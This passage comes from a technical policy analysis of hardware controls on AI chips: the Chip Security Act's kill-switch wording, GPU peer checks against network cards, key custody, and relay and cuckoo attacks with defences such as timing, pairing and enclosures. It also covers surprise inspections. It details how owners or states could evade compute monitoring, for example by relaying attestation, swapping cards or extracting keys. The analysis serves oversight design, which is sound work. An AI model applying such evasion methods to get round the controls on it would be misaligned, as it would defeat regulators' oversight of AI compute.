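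Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page by supporters of the bill, says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The June wording is weaker. Under it, the Act cannot be read as an order to require kill switches, but it does not forbid NVIDIA to build one or change the department's other powers. The draft also requires the department to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, and later allows it to require stronger mechanisms. A future administration might try to use that power for licensing or a peer check, although opponents would cite the clause on kill switches.

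The bill has grown weaker in other ways. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the first deadline went from 180 days in the May 2025 version to a year by March 2026. By Rehman's count, stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until about four years after the Act passes. The March version required security mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June version requires them only as far as the department's recommendations support. The March version also required the final rule to include a duty to report failed checks, which the rule only "may" include under the June version.

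Even the location checks have met resistance. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, later said that NVIDIA's staff had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation. If the industry resists location tracking, it would surely also resist a rule that makes chips stop working.

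### A repair that looked like tampering

Operators' more practical objection is that built-in refusal will sometimes stop a GPU that has nothing wrong with it. Attestation has already produced this kind of false alarm.

Some Hopper GPUs developed faults in their HBM3, the fast memory beside the processor. NVIDIA introduced a repair that blows fuses to switch off the faulty memory channels, so that customers can keep the GPU instead of returning it. But the repair changes the GPU's measurements, and five versions of NVIDIA's driver did not accept the new values. Repaired GPUs could therefore fail attestation even though they worked normally and nobody had tampered with them. NVIDIA advised customers to install a newer driver and, in the meantime, to show the advisory to their security teams.

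In this case, the GPU was the part being checked. But a maker could just as easily repair a network card or BMC in a way that changed its measurements, and the GPU would then reject it even though it was sound. A security team can read an advisory and decide to ignore the alarm, but a GPU can only follow the rules in its firmware. Repeating the check wouldn't help, because the measurements would never match the approved values.

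NVIDIA does not disclose how many GPUs failed attestation for this reason, so the advisory shows that false refusals can happen but not how often.

### How many interruptions would a peer check add?

Meta's Llama 3 run, which Petrie and Aarne cite for its 466 interruptions in 54 days, gives a sense of scale. That is one interruption about every 2.8 hours. With eight GPUs in each server, the run's 16,000 GPUs would fill 2,000 servers. If each server had *f* failed peer checks a year, and every failure stopped the whole run, then

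extra interruptions = 2,000 × *f* × 54/365

One failure per server per year would add about 296 interruptions, an increase of 64%.

| Failed checks per server | Extra interruptions in 54 days | Average time between interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.8 hours |
| One every 10 years | 30 | 2.6 hours |
| One a year | 296 | 1.7 hours |
| One a month | 3,551 | 19 minutes |

A part that fails once a year seems reliable to the owner of one server, but a cluster with 2,000 of them would be interrupted more than five times a day, or 296 times in a 54-day run. If the whole cluster lost half an hour each time, it would lose 148 hours, or 11% of the run. Nobody has measured how often a peer check would fail, so these rates are only illustrative. But operators of large clusters have good reason to worry about even rare failures.

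The network card is a better peer than the BMC on reliability, as it is on evidence, because depending on it would cause fewer new interruptions. If a network card breaks during a large training run, the run is likely to stop anyway, because the server can no longer exchange data properly. But GPUs can keep computing when a BMC fails, so a peer check that relied on the BMC would turn a minor maintenance problem into a lost server.

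### Retries, grace periods and spare cards

The calculation assumes that one failed check stops the run. In the firmware design, the GPU asks for an answer every five minutes and stops only after about three failures in a row. It makes 105,120 requests a year. If each request fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

stops per server per year ≈ 105,120 × *p*³

If 2% of requests failed, each server would stop a little less than once a year, close to the rate that adds 296 interruptions. If 0.1% failed, the chance of even one stop across all 2,000 servers in 54 days would be only about 3%. Lost messages and brief delays are therefore not a serious objection to a peer check.

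Retries don't fix lasting faults, such as a dead card or an unrecognised repair. The worst case is that the operator installs a firmware version on all 2,000 servers and the approved list doesn't include it. The servers would then all fail their checks at about the same time. This would count as one interruption in the table, but it could stop the cluster for a day.

A longer grace period would give the operator time to fix such a fault, but a dishonest owner could exploit it. If the GPU could run for 24 hours after its last successful check, the owner could connect the approved card for one minute each day and compute without it for the rest. A limited number of extensions would be safer. For example, the GPU could allow twelve 24-hour extensions a year and blow a fuse each time it used one. The owner would gain at most 12 unmonitored days a year. This would take 60 fuses over five years,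 and existing GPUs may not have that many to spare.

Spare peers would let the GPUs keep running when a card breaks. The DGX B300 has eight ConnectX-8 cards, so its GPUs could require valid answers from any six. The owner could then replace two cards with unapproved ones and send traffic through them unseen, so this rule would suit a monitor that needs only a sample of the traffic. Spare cards don't protect against a bad list if all eight run the same firmware. An operator could avoid that problem by updating two cards first and the other six only after the GPUs had accepted the new version.

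Slowing the GPU before stopping it, as in the firmware design, would limit how much work each failure destroys. If the operator needed ten minutes at half speed to save the work and move it to a spare server, the run would lose about five minutes of progress plus the time to restart, but it would keep the work done since the last save. The slow period has to end in a full stop, because an owner who wanted to escape monitoring might accept half speed.

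These measures address most of the reliability objection, but they let some computing go unmonitored. A bad list would still be a problem until someone with authority approved a corrected one.

### Who should hold the approval keys?

Whoever holds the key that signs the approved list decides which network cards and firmware the GPU accepts. Someone must similarly decide who gets a licence, and Petrie argues that it should not be the chip makers, because they have a conflict of interest. For example, a maker might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity. In Petrie's scheme, the regulator signs the licences and the maker only distributes them.

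A peer check would give NVIDIA a further conflict of interest, because it sells network cards as well as GPUs. If it controlled the list of approved parts, it could be slow to add a competitor's card, and customers would find it hard to tell whether the reason was security or commercial advantage.

| Who holds the keys | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Can correct a bad list quickly | Could favour its own network cards or its customers |
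| One government | Can enforce its own law | Foreign buyers may fear political use |
| Several regulators | One stolen key is not enough | Slow decisions, and a few lost keys could block all changes |
| Rival states | Neither has to trust the other with sole control | Either could block the other's updates |
| The server's owner | No outside interference | The owner could approve anything, so the check would be worthless |

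Key holders also have to guard against theft and loss. A thief could use a licensing key to issue unlimited licences, or a peer-check key to approve a program that imitates a network card. Losing the keys would do more harm under licensing than under a peer check. Petrie warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the licensing keys, the chips would stop permanently once their last licences ran out. GPUs with a peer check would keep working with the cards already on the list, but nobody could approve new firmware to fix flaws in the old. Petrie recommends keeping backup copies in several places and using separate keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft.

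When authority is split among several parties, requiring more signatures makes an approval harder to forge but easier to block through lost keys. Under Petrie and Aarne's *k*-of-*n* rule, a thief has to steal *k* keys to forge an approval, while losing *n* − *k* + 1 keys makes approval impossible. With five parties and four required signatures, forgery takes four stolen keys, but two lost keys block every change. With three required signatures, both numbers are three.

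With only two rival states, a change can require approval from either one or both, and there is no middle option. If one state's approval is enough, each can exempt its own GPUs. If both must agree, either can block a correction while the other's data centres stand idle. A neutral third party would help if both states trusted it.

A split key would also slow the response to a bad list, when every hour of delay could idle thousands of servers. The GPU's maker could reduce this problem by requiring fewer signatures to return to the previous list. Two of five might be enough, because the parties had already approved everything on it. If they had replaced that list because of a security flaw, however, returning to it should need the full number.

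## Whether a valid answer shows that the peer is in the same server

Whoever holds the approval keys can decide which network cards and BMCs a GPU should accept. The GPU then has only messages to go on. For a peer check to work, a valid signature has to mean that an approved part is doing its job beside the GPU. That is really four claims:

| Claim | How it could be false | What SPDM and DICE show |
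|---|---|---|
| The peer is genuine | A program imitates an approved card | Strong evidence, from the certificate chain and a signature over a fresh nonce |
| It runs approved firmware | The owner has reinstalled an old version | Good evidence about the firmware that started, but not about a later break-in |
| It is in this server | The card is in another rack | Nothing |
| Its limits act on this GPU | The card is in the server, but another card carries the traffic | Nothing |

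SPDM and DICE cannot support the last two claims because a certificate describes the device that signs, not its surroundings. A network card's signed measurements might show that its monitoring function is on, but not that any of this GPU's traffic passes through the card. An approved BMC might cap the power of an idle server while the GPU it answers runs at full speed in another server.

### A genuine chip in the wrong computer

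*Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (Parno, 2008) describes this problem for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements of a computer's software and signs them. Suppose Alice wants to check her computer before she types in a secret. Malware on the computer could forward her requests to a TPM in a machine that the attacker controls and return the answers. The check succeeds because the certificate is genuine and the signature covers Alice's nonce, but the signed measurements describe the attacker's machine. Parno calls this a *cuckoo attack*.

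To find the source of the problem, Parno wrote the situation out in formal logic. Alice trusts her own computer's physical security, and she trusts a TPM in a physically secure computer. These assumptions lead to a contradiction, in which her computer is both trusted and untrusted. The faulty step is this rule:

computer *c* reports that TPM *t* is inside it → TPM *t* is inside computer *c*

Parno offers two alternatives. Alice could connect to the TPM over dedicated wires that malware cannot redirect, or a person she trusts could vouch that this TPM is in this computer. Parno considers the wires more secure.

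A GPU that receives its peer's answers through the host's driver relies on the same faulty rule, because the owner controls the driver. Parno's better remedy, dedicated wires between the GPU and the card, would stop malware from redirecting the messages. But Alice protects her computer, whereas the owner of a monitored server may be the attacker and can rewire the server. The remedy is therefore much weaker here and leaves open who could vouch for the card's position.

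### How far away could the peer be?

A relay adds delay, so the GPU could time each answer. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel one kilometre through optical fibre, so a peer 100 km away would add about 0.5 milliseconds each way, or 1 millisecond per round trip.

The GPU has to detect that millisecond on top of the time the peer needs to sign. In 2008 a typical TPM took half a second or more to sign, so Parno ruled out timing. Newer chips are much faster. Microchip lists 7.2 milliseconds for a P-384 signature by one of its security modules. Alves and colleagues measured about 3.5 milliseconds for signed measurements on a device emulated with a fast desktop processor. Neither figure comes from a BMC or a network card, but they suggest that a few milliseconds is realistic.

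| Distance to the peer | Added round-trip time | Compared with a 7.2-millisecond signature |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 0.1 microseconds | 0.001% |
| 1 km | 10 microseconds | 0.14% |
| 100 km | 1 millisecond | 14% |
| 1,000 km | 10 milliseconds | 139% |

If a card always took exactly 7.2 milliseconds to sign, the GPU could detect from the extra delay that the card was in another city. To detect that it was in the next rack, the GPU would need signing times that varied by less than a ten-thousandth of a millisecond.

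The time limit must also allow for the slowest approved card. Suppose the GPU accepts one model that signs in 3.5 milliseconds and another that takes 7.2. The faster card could then be 370 km away and still answer within the limit. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) raises the same difficulty for checks on a GPU's location. An owner can hide extra distance in normal variation in timing, or speed up the computation and use the time saved to move the chip.

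Messages inside an SPDM session would allow a much tighter limit, because the two devices protect them with shared keys instead of signatures. In tests by Alves and colleagues, the emulated device processed one such request in 13.8 microseconds. A peer one kilometre away would add 10 microseconds, which is large by comparison. But NVIDIA does not list session support for its network cards. The host's operating system can also easily delay a message by more than 10 microseconds, so the GPU would need a direct link to the peer.

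Timing already works for the coarser question of which country a chip is in. The chip answers a signed challenge from servers at known locations, and the delay limits how far away it can be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a rudimentary version has run on H100s, and estimates that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Owners can still distort the result by sending traffic on a detour or over unusually fast private fibre.

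*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says these checks are typically precise to the level of a country. A regulator could therefore use them to show that a GPU and its card were both in Malaysia, for example, which would rule out a relay from abroad, but not to show that they were in the same server or even the same city.

### Timing one bit at a time

*Distance bounding*, a method from the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum, removes the slow signature from the part that the GPU times. In a peer check it would work roughly like this:

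1. The peer chooses a string of secret random bits and commits to them, so that it cannot change them later.
2. The GPU sends one random bit. The peer immediately returns the same bit if its next secret bit is 0, or the opposite bit if it is 1.
3. They repeat this 32 times, and the GPU times every reply.
4. The peer reveals its secret bits and signs a record of the whole exchange.

If the real peer is too far away, a device beside the GPU can reply in time only by guessing. It would guess all 32 bits correctly about once in 4 billion attempts.

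The replies need almost no computation, so distance accounts for much more of the delay. But to distinguish a card in this server from one 10 metres away, the GPU would have to detect a 100-nanosecond difference in delay. That would take a dedicated circuit in both chips and a direct connection between them. SPDM has no timed exchange of this kind, and firmware alone could not add one this precise to existing GPUs and cards.

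### One card for 40,000 GPUs

If the GPU cannot measure distance well, the regulator could at least make a relay expensive. A relay would be cheap if GPUs accepted any card of an approved model, because an owner could run a whole cluster with one card. If each GPU needed an answer every five minutes, a card that signs in 7.2 milliseconds could serve more than 40,000 GPUs, if nothing else slowed it down. Even at a full second per answer, it could serve 300.

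If each GPU is paired with one named card, someone who wanted to replace the cards in 1,000 servers would have to keep all 8,000 originals running somewhere and buy 8,000 others to carry the traffic. The originals could still be in a different room, because pairing identifies the card and not its position, but a room full of network cards with no GPUs would look suspicious to a visitor.

A limit on the number of answers would be simpler to administer, because technicians could still exchange cards freely. Eight GPUs make 96 requests an hour, so if the card's firmware signed at most 120 answers an hour, it could serve all eight with some room for retries, but it could never serve more than ten.

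However, the limit creates a new way to cause an outage. NVIDIA's cards do not authenticate requesters, so any program that can send requests could use up the hour's answers and leave the GPUs locked. To prevent this, the card would have to authenticate each GPU before answering. Data-centre GPUs since Hopper have the identity keys for this, but the cards would need new firmware.

### Making one chip's key depend on another

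The closest published guidance on attacks between two chips in a server is Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), a draft for public review. An *interposer* is a device that an attacker inserts on the wires between a processor and its TPM. It can read, alter, drop or redirect messages. For example, it could send the true measurements to a second TPM while the real TPM receives false ones. The attacker may not need to open the server, because some servers already have a programmable logic chip on those wires that a remote attacker might take over.

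The draft's main defence makes the processor's key depend on which TPM it uses. During start-up, firmware measures the TPM's public key, and a root of trust inside the processor's package combines the result with its own DICE secret. In simplified form:

new CDI = KDF(old CDI, H(TPM's public key))

The TPM's key also appears in the processor's certificate. If an attacker swaps in another TPM, the processor derives a different key, and a remote verifier can detect the swap. Each later stage of start-up checks that the TPM still has the same key. If messages go missing, the software gives up its access to the processor's key until the next restart.

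A GPU could include its peer's public key in its own attestation key in the same way. The GPU's report to a regulator would then identify the card that answered it. The regulator could investigate a card that appeared in thousands of reports, or one that belonged to a different server. CHIPS Alliance lists authentication to a separate TPM among Caliptra's uses, so an open design already supports something similar.

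The regulator would also need to know which parts belong together. The Trusted Computing Group leaves it to the remote verifier to decide this, and the verifier can consult a certificate listing the platform's parts. This is a form of Parno's second remedy, in which somebody trustworthy vouches for the chip's location. But a factory certificate describes the server only as it shipped. Ansari discusses a registry that would track AI chips from fabrication to destruction, much as inspectors account for nuclear material. For a peer check, the registry would also have to cover network cards, and technicians would have to update it after every repair.

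The defence in the draft does not measure distance. If an interposer forwards every message unchanged to the right TPM in another room, that TPM still receives the true measurements, so the defence does not need to detect the relay. In a peer check, the same relay could defeat the purpose, because a card in another room may no longer handle the GPU's traffic.

The group's preferred solution avoids the wires by keeping measurements in the root of trust inside the processor's package. A peer check cannot avoid the wires, because a BMC or network card is outside the GPU's package.

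### When the card has to carry the data

Distance matters because a distant card is usually not monitoring the right GPU. If the GPU could communicate with other servers only through the approved card, and the card inspected all of that traffic, the card could be in the next room and its location would hardly matter.

Petrie and Aarne call a component in this position an *interlock*. In their design, it is the only path by which data and instructions can enter the accelerator. They would also encrypt traffic between servers, and each monitoring processor would send its key only to approved destinations. An unapproved card could then pass the data along but not read it, and a regulator could restrict a training run to a fixed group of GPUs. They estimate that encrypting an H100's PCIe traffic would take the equivalent of about 0.5% of its computing power, compared with 3% for NVLink.

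For a peer check to work, the GPU itself would have to refuse unencrypted traffic and accept keys only from the card that answered its challenge. Otherwise, the owner could leave the approved card in its slot to answer challenges while a second card handled the traffic.

A cheaper test would check whether the card has a fast connection to the GPU. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests checking that many chips are in one data centre by giving them a task that only neighbouring machines could finish in time. Similarly, the GPU could send the card 10 gigabytes of random data and require a keyed hash of it in return. The transfer would take 0.1 seconds at 800 gigabits per second, but 8 seconds over a 10-gigabit-per-second link to another building. An owner could still pass with a fast enough link, but would need one for every card. The test also would not show where the GPU's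 ordinary traffic went.

This approach is much less useful for a BMC, because a BMC's power readings are meaningful only if they come from the GPU's own server. It also doesn't help with a model that fits in one server.

### Sealing the GPU and its peer in one box

With a suitable enclosure, a signature could also be evidence of location. Petrie and Aarne describe a key that a device derives from the physical properties of its enclosure, such as the electrical behaviour of a conductive mesh in the walls. Cutting the mesh changes those properties, so the device can no longer derive the key. If a GPU and a network card in the same box each derived a secret from the same mesh, each could verify that the other was part of that box. A card removed from the box could no longer answer.

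Nobody sells an AI server like this, and building one would be difficult. A single B200 produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, and air or liquid has to carry that heat out of the enclosure. A larger box is easier to design but contains more parts that can fail, and technicians cannot open it without destroying the key. The manufacturer could build in spare parts so the system would keep working after a few failures. Deriving the key may also take seconds, so the box would need separate sensors to stop a fast attack.

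Petrie and Aarne distinguish *tamper-evident* enclosures, which show an inspector that someone has opened them, from *tamper-responsive* enclosures, which act by themselves, for example by permanently disabling the accelerator. A tamper-evident enclosure is simpler and would suit a company that expects inspections, but a tamper-responsive one is necessary if the owner might not let inspectors in.

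The strongest existing products protect much smaller devices. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, only four devices on sale had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, but Petrie and Aarne thought a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

### What an inspector could learn by removing the card

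The GPU cannot measure whether the card answering it is in the same server, but an inspector can test this by removing the approved cards from a randomly chosen server. The server should immediately lose its connection to the rest of the cluster. If it doesn't, other cards are carrying its traffic. The GPUs should stop within 15 minutes, when their last permission runs out. If they keep running, something outside the server is answering for the missing cards.

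This test needs no new hardware, and a modest sample is enough to find widespread cheating. If the owner has altered 5% of the servers, testing 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered server. If only 1% are altered, the chance falls to about 45%. The test would interrupt any job running on the server, so inspectors would have to accept that disruption or wait for a planned pause. They would also have to arrive at short notice, because the owner could put the approved cards back before a scheduled visit.

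Inspectors also need to confirm that the machines they see are real. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, to replace machines that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that equipment works, and suggest attestation from a powered-on chip as stronger proof than a serial number. An inspector could request that attestation from the network card over a direct cable, which would prevent a relay through the host.

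They also suggest asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours, to confirm that they are still in the right country. A regulator could do the same with network cards. But an approved card kept in a storeroom all year could arrive as quickly as one from a working server, so this would not replace a visit.

### Three kinds of owner

If the owner is only careless, a valid answer is nearly enough to show that the peer is in the same server. A careless owner may forget an update, install the wrong firmware or put a card in the wrong server after a repair, but has no reason to build a relay. The signature and firmware hash catch the first two mistakes and pairing catches the third, so the card's position is very unlikely to be wrong in any way that matters.

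A company that wants to avoid detection might build a relay if it expected not to be caught. The relay could be a small software change that only a few engineers knew about. To escape a monitor in the network card, however, the company would also have to send its traffic through something else. In a cluster of 2,000 servers with eight cards each, that could mean ordering 16,000 replacement cards and having technicians install them. Petrie and Aarne expect such a company to confine its cheating to a few trusted employees, though they also point to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which involved dozens.

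Against this company, a peer check with pairing and surprise inspections could be quite effective, even though the check doesn't show the GPU's peer is in the same server. Without pairing and inspections, the company might need only one approved card and a few engineers to defeat the check, so a valid answer would be weak evidence of monitoring. An answer from a BMC would be even weaker evidence, because the company could move the BMC out of the way without new network cards.

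A state has more people and may control the whole site. Petrie and Aarne imagine a state using hundreds of specialists to violate a treaty secretly, or thousands to violate it openly. The state might also have helped design the system and left a weakness in it.

The security of the chips themselves is then uncertain. The Trusted Computing Group excludes attacks that open a chip's package or steal its built-in secret. Gu and colleagues likewise say that NVIDIA's confidential computing does not protect against attacks that open the chip. Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a GPU may be able to extract its keys. If a network card's keys could also be extracted, a program beside the GPU could use them to answer as the card, and neither pairing nor perfect timing would reveal it.

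Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small manufacturing differences instead of keys. In tests on 24 H200 GPUs, they matched each result to the right GPU 98.8% of the time, or every time when they used the better of two runs. This might eventually help a regulator recognise a GPU whose key someone had copied. But they tested only GPUs, and a GPU would need a similar method to identify its network card. Each run also takes about 2.9 seconds, and a 1% variation in that time could mask the extra delay from a peer 2,900 km away.

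*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also lists drawbacks of any scheme in which a state's own chips help verify its compliance, including unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers. It warns that insecure chips may need replacing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expresses doubt that even the H100's rollback protection is secure enough for this purpose.

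If a state accepts inspectors, they can seal servers, return without warning and remove cards to see whether the GPUs stop. If the state later expels them, the other parties will know from the expulsion that something is wrong, but the GPUs may go on receiving valid answers.
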